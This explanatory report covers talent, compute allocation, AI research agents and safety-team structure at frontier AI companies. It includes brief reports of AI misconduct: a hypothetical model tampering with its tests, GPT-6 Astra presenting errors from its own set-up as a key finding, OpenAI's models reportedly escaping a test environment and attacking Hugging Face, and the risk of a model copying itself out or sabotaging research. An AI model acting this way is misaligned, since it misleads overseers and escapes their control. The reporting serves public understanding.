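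*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) looks at why staff left Thinking Machines. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff said the reason was mostly money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion, but it couldn't pay many people the cash salaries of an established company, and its shares were riskier than those of OpenAI or Meta. It may also have struggled to get enough chips. The same researcher said that staff had been frustrated about the direction of the product, though this had recently improved, and suspected that OpenAI wanted to damage the start-up's fundraising.

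The three may have had a motive other than pay. According to the article, they returned to OpenAI's product division rather than its research division, so they may have wanted to build things that people would use. Thinking Machines had released only one product at the time, a tool for adapting existing models.

Chinese developers mostly hire from a different pool. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, used published affiliations to trace the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China.

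### Notice periods and non-competes

Zoph could change employers in a day because California does not enforce non-compete agreements, which forbid a departing employee to join a rival for some period. The main exception is for owners who sell their business. Most American employees can also leave without notice. Companies in California rely instead on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law, which stop people from taking documents or code, but employees still leave with the knowledge in their heads.

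British courts enforce a non-compete if they consider it reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them in London, for six months in some cases and up to a year for senior researchers, who stayed on the payroll meanwhile. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind staff kept contacting him in despair, asking how to get out. Google said it used such terms selectively. China also allows non-competes for senior and technical staff, for up to two years, if the employer pays compensation.

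Much of what a researcher knows about training a frontier model may be out of date after a year, so non-competes slow the spread of methods between companies. They also make it harder for researchers to leave an employer whose conduct they dislike, unless their next job is outside the industry.

### Who stays

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles and other public data, published retention figures for four AI companies in May 2025. Among people hired at least two years earlier, Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

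These figures predate Meta's big offers and Anthropic's listing, and they depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Anthropic's 80% covers a few hundred people at most, because the company was so small two years earlier. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much, but the movement of staff was lopsided enough that Anthropic was probably the more attractive employer that year.

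A departure may reflect a company's strategy rather than a failure to keep someone. OpenAI lost its second-in-command, its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and several safety leaders in July and August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributes the changes mostly to strategy, and one of its sources called them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

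### Does the mission matter?

The companies often say that people join and stay because they believe in the mission. OpenAI's early years offer some support for this. Its tax filing shows that it paid Ilya Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, a lot for a charity, but he told The New York Times that he had turned down offers several times larger. Because OpenAI was still a nonprofit, he had no shares to make up the difference.

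Anthropic's experience in 2025 is harder to interpret. Dario Amodei said that he would not match Meta's offers to individual employees because it would be unfair to their colleagues, and that many of his staff had refused to talk to Meta. He argued that Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, which nobody can buy. But staying also turned out to be very profitable. On Sacra's figures, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Shares worth $10 million at the first valuation would have been worth around $150 million at the second, or somewhat less after allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold in between. Staff could not be sure of that in advance, but they knew more than most people about how Anthropic's models were improving.

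Meta hired away one of Safe Superintelligence's three founders, even though that company has about as pure a mission as any in the field. By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had also left the company. Money isn't enough on its own either. Two of Meta's recruits went back to OpenAI within about a month of joining in 2025, and OpenAI's hires in 2026 include a prominent researcher from the leadership of Meta's laboratory (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*).

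Researchers also care about compute and colleagues. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the people he was recruiting wanted as many chips and as few subordinates as possible. Researchers need chips to test ideas at full scale, and most would rather work with people they can learn from. Both preferences make recruiting easier for whichever company is already ahead.

A company's mission probably affects where researchers choose to work when the pay and compute are similar. There is much less evidence that it keeps many of them when another company offers far more of both. Anthropic has rarely had to rely on its mission alone, because it has been able to offer its staff a great deal of money as well as a mission they like.

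### Equity and the willingness to slow down

A researcher with $16 million of unvested stock units, Anthropic's average at the listing price, might believe that a new model needs six more months of safety work. If the delay lowered the share price by 10%, the researcher would lose $1.6 million on paper. Resigning in protest would forfeit the whole $16 million. Equity therefore gives staff a reason to dislike delays, and a much stronger reason not to quit over a release they think is dangerous.

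They won't necessarily act on it. People who have already sold some shares are rich enough to risk their jobs, and many would presumably accept a loss to prevent a catastrophe. The greater danger may be that they come to believe the model is safe because that belief is convenient, which is hard to detect from outside. Even in OpenAI's 2023 revolt, nobody can separate the effect of the staff's pending share sale from that of their loyalty to Altman.

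The special shares that let Anthropic's employees vote on a disputed director have no economic rights, but those employees will usually own ordinary shares too.

The prospect of a stock market listing adds to the pressure. Altman cited concerns about AI safety in September 2026 when he said OpenAI would not go public that year, though critics suspected that its finances were part of the reason (Ingham). By December the company reportedly wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of gaining users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

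Giving equity away might weaken the incentive. Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares to charity, and recorded $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions in the third quarter, nearly twice its expense for share awards. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear that cost. The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. At the listing price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, so each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

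A 10% fall in the share price would then cost the founder $400 million personally instead of $2 billion. But the charities would lose the other $1.6 billion, so a founder who cares about the charities' work still has a reason to want the price to rise. That reason may even be harder to resist than greed, because founders can tell themselves that the money will do good.

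## How research is directed and divided

A general-AI company has many more ideas than it has the compute to test, so its managers direct research largely by deciding which experiments get compute. These decisions are a more reliable guide to the company's priorities than a list of its teams.

### From an idea to a product

Suppose a researcher at a large company thinks of a change to the neural network that should help it follow long documents. She writes a page or two about it and shows it to colleagues. She hardly needs permission for this, because the idea has so far taken only her own time.

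Next she trains several small models of increasing size, with and without the change, and compares their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the improvement holds as the models get bigger, it will probably hold in a much larger one. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Her team usually has enough chips for tests of this size, so its leader can approve them.

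A more convincing test might need thousands of chips for weeks, and the researcher then has to ask more senior people for them. OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Many ideas are presumably dropped at this stage even though no one has shown that they were bad.

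If the large test works, the leaders of the next big training run decide whether to include the change. They tend to be cautious, because they can't test every combination of new ideas and a mistake could waste months of work on an enormous number of chips. Other staff also have to write the tests and build the software that the change needs. OpenAI's account of its own research, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), warns that a failure at any one of these steps can hold up the whole process.

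Product managers make the final decision on whether customers get an improvement. They may reject a change that makes the model better but too slow or too expensive to run.

### Compute sets the priorities

A team of twenty people with 10,000 chips can run an experiment that needs 10,000 chip-days in one day, while a team of the same size with 100 chips would take more than three months. The two teams look equal on an organisation chart, but only the first can do research at the frontier.

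Experiments use far more compute than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only a small part going to those final runs.

Even a neutral rule for sharing chips can determine a company's strategy. David Luan, who worked on large language models at both OpenAI and Google, has described how Google Brain gave its researchers credits to spend on chips. Anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade about twenty colleagues to stop their own work. This system made a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, very hard to build at Google, so executives never had to reject one.

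A safety restriction on one model can also speed up work on others, because companies can quickly reassign the compute. In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, OpenAI cut the chips allocated to Astra-class models by a further 59.2% and gave 17.2% more to its other models, which offset about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, which covered only reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training.

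Outsiders rarely see how these companies allocate compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company thinks the public should be able to track. Otherwise, a company could give its safety researchers less compute than it promised without the public knowing.

### Independent projects and large bets

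Google Brain and FAIR, the research laboratory that Yann LeCun set up at Facebook (now Meta) in 2013, let their researchers choose many of their own projects. This suits a field in which nobody knows which idea will work. In 2017, for example, eight Google researchers working without a grand plan from management published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models.

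Independent projects are a poor way to produce one very large model. By 2022, Google was funding two efforts to build language models, with Brain working on PaLM and DeepMind on Chinchilla. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, has recalled writing a one-page memo in which he called this arrangement stupid because it split the company's compute, best people and ideas.

Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and put Demis Hassabis in charge. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist and helped lead the joint effort to build a single family of models, Gemini, which Google first released that December. In 2024 the company also moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind, making the research laboratory responsible for a consumer product. DeepMind also became more secretive. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the laboratory was holding back some papers on generative AI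 for six months to protect its lead.

The merger was a large bet that seems to have succeeded. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. However, this took two and a half years, and Google also had its own chips and huge profits to spend, so the merger doesn't fully explain the result.

Meta kept its older laboratory, FAIR, while moving its priorities elsewhere. FAIR researchers built the first Llama language model, which Meta released in February 2023, but a separate product group soon took over the work. After Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, Alexandr Wang divided the new Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups: a small one called TBD Lab to train frontier models, FAIR for long-term research, and one each for products and infrastructure.

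That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the laboratory but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. FAIR still existed, but it was no longer the centre of Meta's research. LeCun, who has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, left to start a company based on a different approach. Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Unlike Llama, it was not available for outsiders to download.

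Meta and Google each gave up some variety in their research to build a larger model. This was probably a sensible response to competition, but it relies on executives choosing the right approach, and researchers with other ideas have fewer chances to show that the executives are wrong.

### OpenAI's turn towards ChatGPT

OpenAI committed heavily to language models earlier than its rivals, and by 2026 some of its researchers thought this focus was crowding out everything else. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI often denied requests for compute from people working on other things, or gave them too little to test their ideas properly. The teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora felt neglected, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it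 was closing the Sora app.

The most clearly scientific dispute involved Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on "reasoning" models. He wanted to work on continuous learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. Current models mostly stop learning when training ends. People close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and compute, leading to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki reportedly doubted Tworek's specific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Tworek left in January after seven years at the company.

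Another former senior employee said that OpenAI was willing in theory to support other kinds of research, but that "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", including hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. He also argued that releasing products improves the science, because researchers learn faster from real use.

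Chen and his critics could both be right. Research on language models can be long-term and foundational, and a company can have hundreds of small projects while a few large ones use most of its chips. Chen gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much compute went to ideas that might replace the current approach rather than improve it.

Commercial pressure certainly played a part. Sam Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Gemini 3 came out, and a former employee quoted in The Irish Times said that companies wanted the best model every quarter. OpenAI's progress since then suggests that Pachocki was right to expect much more from language models. It doesn't show whether Tworek was wrong, because OpenAI never gave his idea comparable resources.

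### One goal and no product

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid this conflict by having no product. Ilya Sutskever, who runs it, defended the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the company had raised $3 billion, and that larger rivals had less of an advantage in research than people would expect from their budgets, because they use much of their compute to serve customers and many of their staff to build product features. He also argued that researchers don't need the largest possible training run to show that a new idea works.

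That is a good argument for the early stages of research but not for the last one, because a company that finds a better method still has to train a frontier model with it. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than three times Sutskever's $3 billion.

Sutskever was also less committed to the strategy than he had been in 2024. He still thought it had merit, but told Patel the company might release something earlier if superintelligence was a long way off, or because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. By the start of 2026, the original promise to build nothing except superintelligence had therefore become a default plan that the company might change. Safe Superintelligence publishes so little about its work that outsiders can't easily tell whether it kept to the plan in 2026.

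### AI agents as research staff

Companies now also use AI agents for research work. An agent is a model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, such as writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. Researchers often run several agents at once. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October the average had reached 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

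Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers asked AI agents for help instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. But the agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the company's research priorities.

The company measured how well this works in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. It estimated how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them:

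| Type of task | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 35%, up from 13% in March |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows probably comes from how clear the task is. An agent monitoring a training run mostly watches for numbers that look wrong. Code that serves models has to work quickly on thousands of chips, and a small mistake can slow down or break the whole system.

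The improvement since March may be due to better models, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated and may have learned to avoid the ones that agents fail.

Agents that fail at more than half their tasks can still save a researcher time. Suppose she delegates ten tasks that would each take her three hours, and needs half an hour to check each result. If the agents succeed 46% of the time, they save her about 14 hours, and after five hours of checking she gains almost nine. At a 25% success rate she gains only two and a half hours, and missing one bad error could easily waste more time than that.

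The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, which is less than the average salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary. This total uses the list prices that customers pay, which are presumably higher than what it costs OpenAI to run the models. But the company could have used the same chips to serve paying customers, so the list price is still informative. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day, which would be about $5.8 million over 250 days.

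These annual figures will soon be out of date. The median in mid-August was just over $600 a day, a quarter of October's level. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Growth that fast can't last long, because the company would run out of chips.

Epoch AI's staff gave six recent models tasks from their own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the work over to the model. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

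An earlier round of the tests, with slightly older models, produced an example of poor research judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, when its own set-up had caused them. A careless reader could have built further research on that result.

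OpenAI's figures and Epoch's are compatible because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate and can throw away the failures, while Epoch tested whether it could hand over set tasks without anyone fixing the result. OpenAI's staff also complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

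Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate, which is a good reason to want an outside check.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of benchmarks and methods, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic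 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The finding is still stronger than a company's own count of agent hours, because it concerns how fast the models improved.

### Plans for recursive self-improvement

The companies hope agents will help build better models, which will then make better agents. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Hassabis said in 2025 that such a system was a few years away.

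Faster coding alone won't produce runaway progress. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half weeks. Researchers would then need more chips to go much faster, which would give even more power to the executives who allocate those chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove others. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Agents could also find ways to learn more from each experiment.

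As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's business depends on recursive self-improvement. Shareholders would therefore have a reason to object if the company delayed it. The directors could defend a delay by citing Anthropic's public purpose, which the S-1 gives as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

Anthropic has also called for the whole industry to slow down, under the name "pacing the frontier". But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't take most of the steps on its own. The exception is its plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams.

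OpenAI's position is similarly awkward. It admits it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says rapid self-improvement may not be desirable at all. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, the same weekend OpenAI published its September figures, Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

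Kaplan wrote in December that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". Anthropic's business plan is compatible with this only if people can still supervise the work as agents do more of it. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude found the fault in a broken software pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer made the final decision, but had only Claude's tests to rely on unless he or she checked the repair independently, which would take up the time that a company saves by using agents.

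## Where safety teams sit and what power they have

A company's safety teams study, measure or reduce harm from its models. If the company trains models faster, it also has to find their faults faster, and much of that work falls to these teams. What they achieve depends on how many people and how much compute they have, whom they report to, and whether anyone has to listen when they ask for a delay. OpenAI has changed whom its safety teams report to several times since 2023.

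### Kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers might, for example, reward a model for admitting that it failed at a task, then check whether it is equally honest about tasks it wasn't trained on. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside the network so that they don't have to rely on the model's own explanation of how it reached an answer. Both groups need a lot of compute and access to the model itself.

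Other staff test models for dangerous abilities. They may give a model a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in, or ask biologists whether its advice would help someone make a pathogen. Safeguards staff try to stop misuse, mainly by building classifiers, which are smaller models that screen conversations and block the harmful ones. Policy staff advise executives and governments on questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether the company is ready for AGI.

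The people companies count as safety staff do very different jobs. A company could double its safety staff by hiring people to catch fraudsters and make no progress on controlling a superintelligence.

### Separate or embedded

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it when its code passes tests. The model learns to tamper with the tests. A separate safety group that receives the model two weeks before launch may well discover this. The group's head has no stake in the launch date and can take the problem straight to the chief executive. But fixing it might take a month of retraining, and the sales staff have already promised the model to customers.

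A safety researcher inside the training team could notice the tampering in the first week and change the reward in an afternoon. She would probably also get the chips she needed, because the model's training budget would cover her experiment. Her position is much weaker if the fix makes the model worse at something customers pay for. Her manager is responsible for the model's performance, decides on her promotion, and can drop the matter before anyone outside the team hears of it.

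A separate safety team needs its own compute budget, which executives can easily cut. Safety researchers embedded in other teams share a bigger budget, but only for work that their managers think will help the model. Research on systems that don't exist yet gets little of that budget because it rarely improves the next product.

Companies can combine embedded and separate safety teams. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba Cloud has one layer of safety work in the team that makes its Qwen models and another in Alibaba's security team. A company could also embed most of its safety staff and keep a small separate group with the power to stop a release. The embedded staff would need to report directly to that group, because otherwise their warnings would go through the managers they were criticising.

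Some of the work can happen outside the company. In March 2026, OpenAI's foundation committed to invest at least $1 billion within a year. One core area is "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and basic safety research. Outsiders are the most independent but usually have the least access. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers need its approval to publish results from before a model's release, and that they had finished their latest tests only after the model was widely used inside the company.

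### OpenAI's teams since 2023

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a successor and divided the work among three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. Safety Systems would handle the safe release of models, Preparedness would assess the risks of new ones, and Superalignment would work on AI more capable than people. OpenAI later added two smaller teams concerned with strategy and the company's mission.

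| Team | Period | Work | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling superintelligence | OpenAI moved its roughly 25 remaining staff to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI divided the staff among other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's mission | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams |
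| Preparedness | Since late 2023 | Assessing catastrophic risks | Disputed |
| Safety Systems | Since 2023 | Releasing models safely | Under a vice president of research and safety since July 2026 |

### The 20% pledge

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment effort. In the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said the goal was to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

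OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and none of what it would buy later. If the company's compute tripled every year, that fifth would be less than 7% of the total by mid-2024 and about 2% by mid-2025. Many people thought the pledge covered a fifth of all the company's compute, including what it bought later, and OpenAI did little to correct them.

The main evidence on whether the team got the computing power it was promised is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which draws on conversations with about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. The team had an allocation in OpenAI's budget, which executives reviewed every quarter, and could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews. Executives routinely turned these requests down. Bob McGrew, then vice president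 of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Five sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and lost his standing in the company. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start. The team still produced some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said it had to give up more ambitious ideas.

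According to Tech Brew, a business newsletter, a 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the team received only around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Even that figure doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, the team was on schedule. But OpenAI disbanded it after ten months, when both leaders resigned.

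In August 2024, Altman wrote that the pledged 20% was for safety efforts across the entire company. Leike had described a much narrower purpose a year earlier. Under Altman's version, OpenAI could presumably count the chips that screen ChatGPT conversations for abuse, and nobody outside the company can check the total without a breakdown.

The reporting is strong evidence that OpenAI gave the team far less than its members had reason to expect. Nearly all the sources were anonymous, but several agreed on the details, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the literal terms, mostly because it wrote them loosely.

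### From Superalignment to one head of research and safety

When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they wanted a tight feedback loop between safety work and the models under development. They put less weight on theories about how to control future systems. OpenAI then placed the Superalignment researchers in its wider research division. Holmes thought the change might help, but acknowledged in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics had good reason to doubt it would give safety enough priority.

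AGI Readiness ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, published his message to colleagues. According to the message, the economists on his team went to OpenAI's new chief economist, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was then building.

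Obsolete suggests that executives may have stopped listening to Brundage. He said that they would mostly agree with his verdict, that OpenAI had offered to support his later work, and that he was leaving partly because its limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. His case is weaker evidence of hostility to safety than the refusals to provide compute. But his advisory team did not continue after he left, which shows how much such a team can depend on one senior person.

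Platformer, a technology newsletter, revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded Mission Alignment, and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". The team's seven people promoted the company's mission and could not replace the roughly 25 on Superalignment who did experiments on controlling AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* is therefore misleading when it calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. By 2026 OpenAI had a separate Alignment team for technical work, under Mia Glaese.

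In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese too and made her vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, left the company. Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff and a statement to WIRED. In the memo, he linked the faster pace of training to "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In the statement, he said that safety work should be part of frontier-model development, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

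Chen's reasoning makes sense for a company that trains models in quick succession. If a group reviews each model at the end, models have to wait for it, and everyone has a motive to hurry the review. Critics reply that a safety team inside a research division has less leverage to delay a product. Glaese now has to weigh research progress against safety herself, whereas two executives with different jobs might have disagreed and taken the matter to Altman. Her background in alignment may help, but OpenAI could give the post to someone else at any time.

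The change also came when experienced staff were scarce, and an earlier role in decisions is worth less if the people who would fill it keep leaving. Gizmodo noted that Achiam had resigned a few days before Heidecke's exit became public. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July. WIRED, as cited by Axios, described a messy reorganisation of the teams that oversee alignment for the most powerful models.

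### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI's Preparedness team has repeatedly lost its leader. In July 2024 the company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare applications. A spokesperson said at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, had taken over all governance. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.

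The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biological risk and hacking, and Scandinaro had moved to work on recursive self-improvement. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its account as of 18 August.

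The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether specialists who share a boss still count as a team. OpenAI had called the work distributed as early as 2025, but its answers for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index still listed Preparedness among its safety teams. The more important change may be that Scandinaro no longer has the job of looking at all the catastrophic risks together. If that is now Jain's job, she has to do it alongside the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

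Somebody needs to assess a model's abilities together, because they can be more dangerous in combination than apart. In its answers to the institute, OpenAI gives the example of a model with strong hacking skills that can also work alone for long periods. Such a model might succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging the company's research. The cybersecurity specialists could judge its hacking skills correctly and still miss that danger.

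On the other hand, a central team can accumulate warnings that nobody acts on. The Next Web points out that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. OpenAI also imposed its restrictions on Astra in August, after the change, so the new arrangement didn't prevent caution in that case. The company has not said who made the decision, which might have been Jain's staff or executives well above them.

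### Other companies

The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies to name their technical safety teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers. Five returned the survey, and only one gave a number:

| Company | Teams named | Technical safety staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight sub-teams and projects | No number |
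| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer printed | No number |
| Meta | A team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and an AI security team | No number |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |
| xAI | Did not return the survey | No number |

On a different survey question, the institute printed an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under both OpenAI's name and Google DeepMind's. The answers about teams seem to be in the right columns, since they contain the companies' own team names and links. OpenAI's answer about its teams went out of date almost at once, because Heidecke, one of the two leaders it named, left in the month the index came out.

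Z.ai deserves some credit for answering, but its figure is not a count of alignment researchers. It described the Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Z.ai may have other people who study longer-term risks, though it named none.

Anthropic's list covers the widest range of work, from research on the insides of models to safeguards against misuse. The company said it began as a safety research lab, and Leike went there after leaving OpenAI. But the teams it named could include a hundred of its 5,300 employees or a thousand, and the list doesn't show how often those teams change a product decision.

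Google DeepMind published nothing in the survey, but its safety researchers had publicly described their organisation in August 2024. One team worked on the risks of AGI and another trained current Gemini models to behave safely, both within a safety organisation led by Anca Dragan. This puts some staff close to the product and gives others time for longer research. The institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body inside the company, if any, can halt a release independently of its executives.

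Meta said in its answer that one team handles preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and alignment. The team is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's models. The people who look for faults therefore work in the same division as the people who build the models, although the two groups could still have separate managers.

The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but they had only public material, so they could have missed people who don't publish. They also criticized xAI for having no procedure that connects its danger thresholds to release decisions, which would leave even a good safety team with little to enforce.

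### Counting people and papers

The best-known estimate of a company's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI had roughly 1,700 employees that autumn, so 16 would be about 1%.

Kokotajlo counted from his own knowledge of colleagues, partly after leaving OpenAI himself. The departures were real, and Fortune named eight of the people who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. But his count depends on who he thought was working on AGI safety. OpenAI could have produced a much larger figure by including everyone who worked on misuse, or a smaller one by excluding researchers who also improved products.

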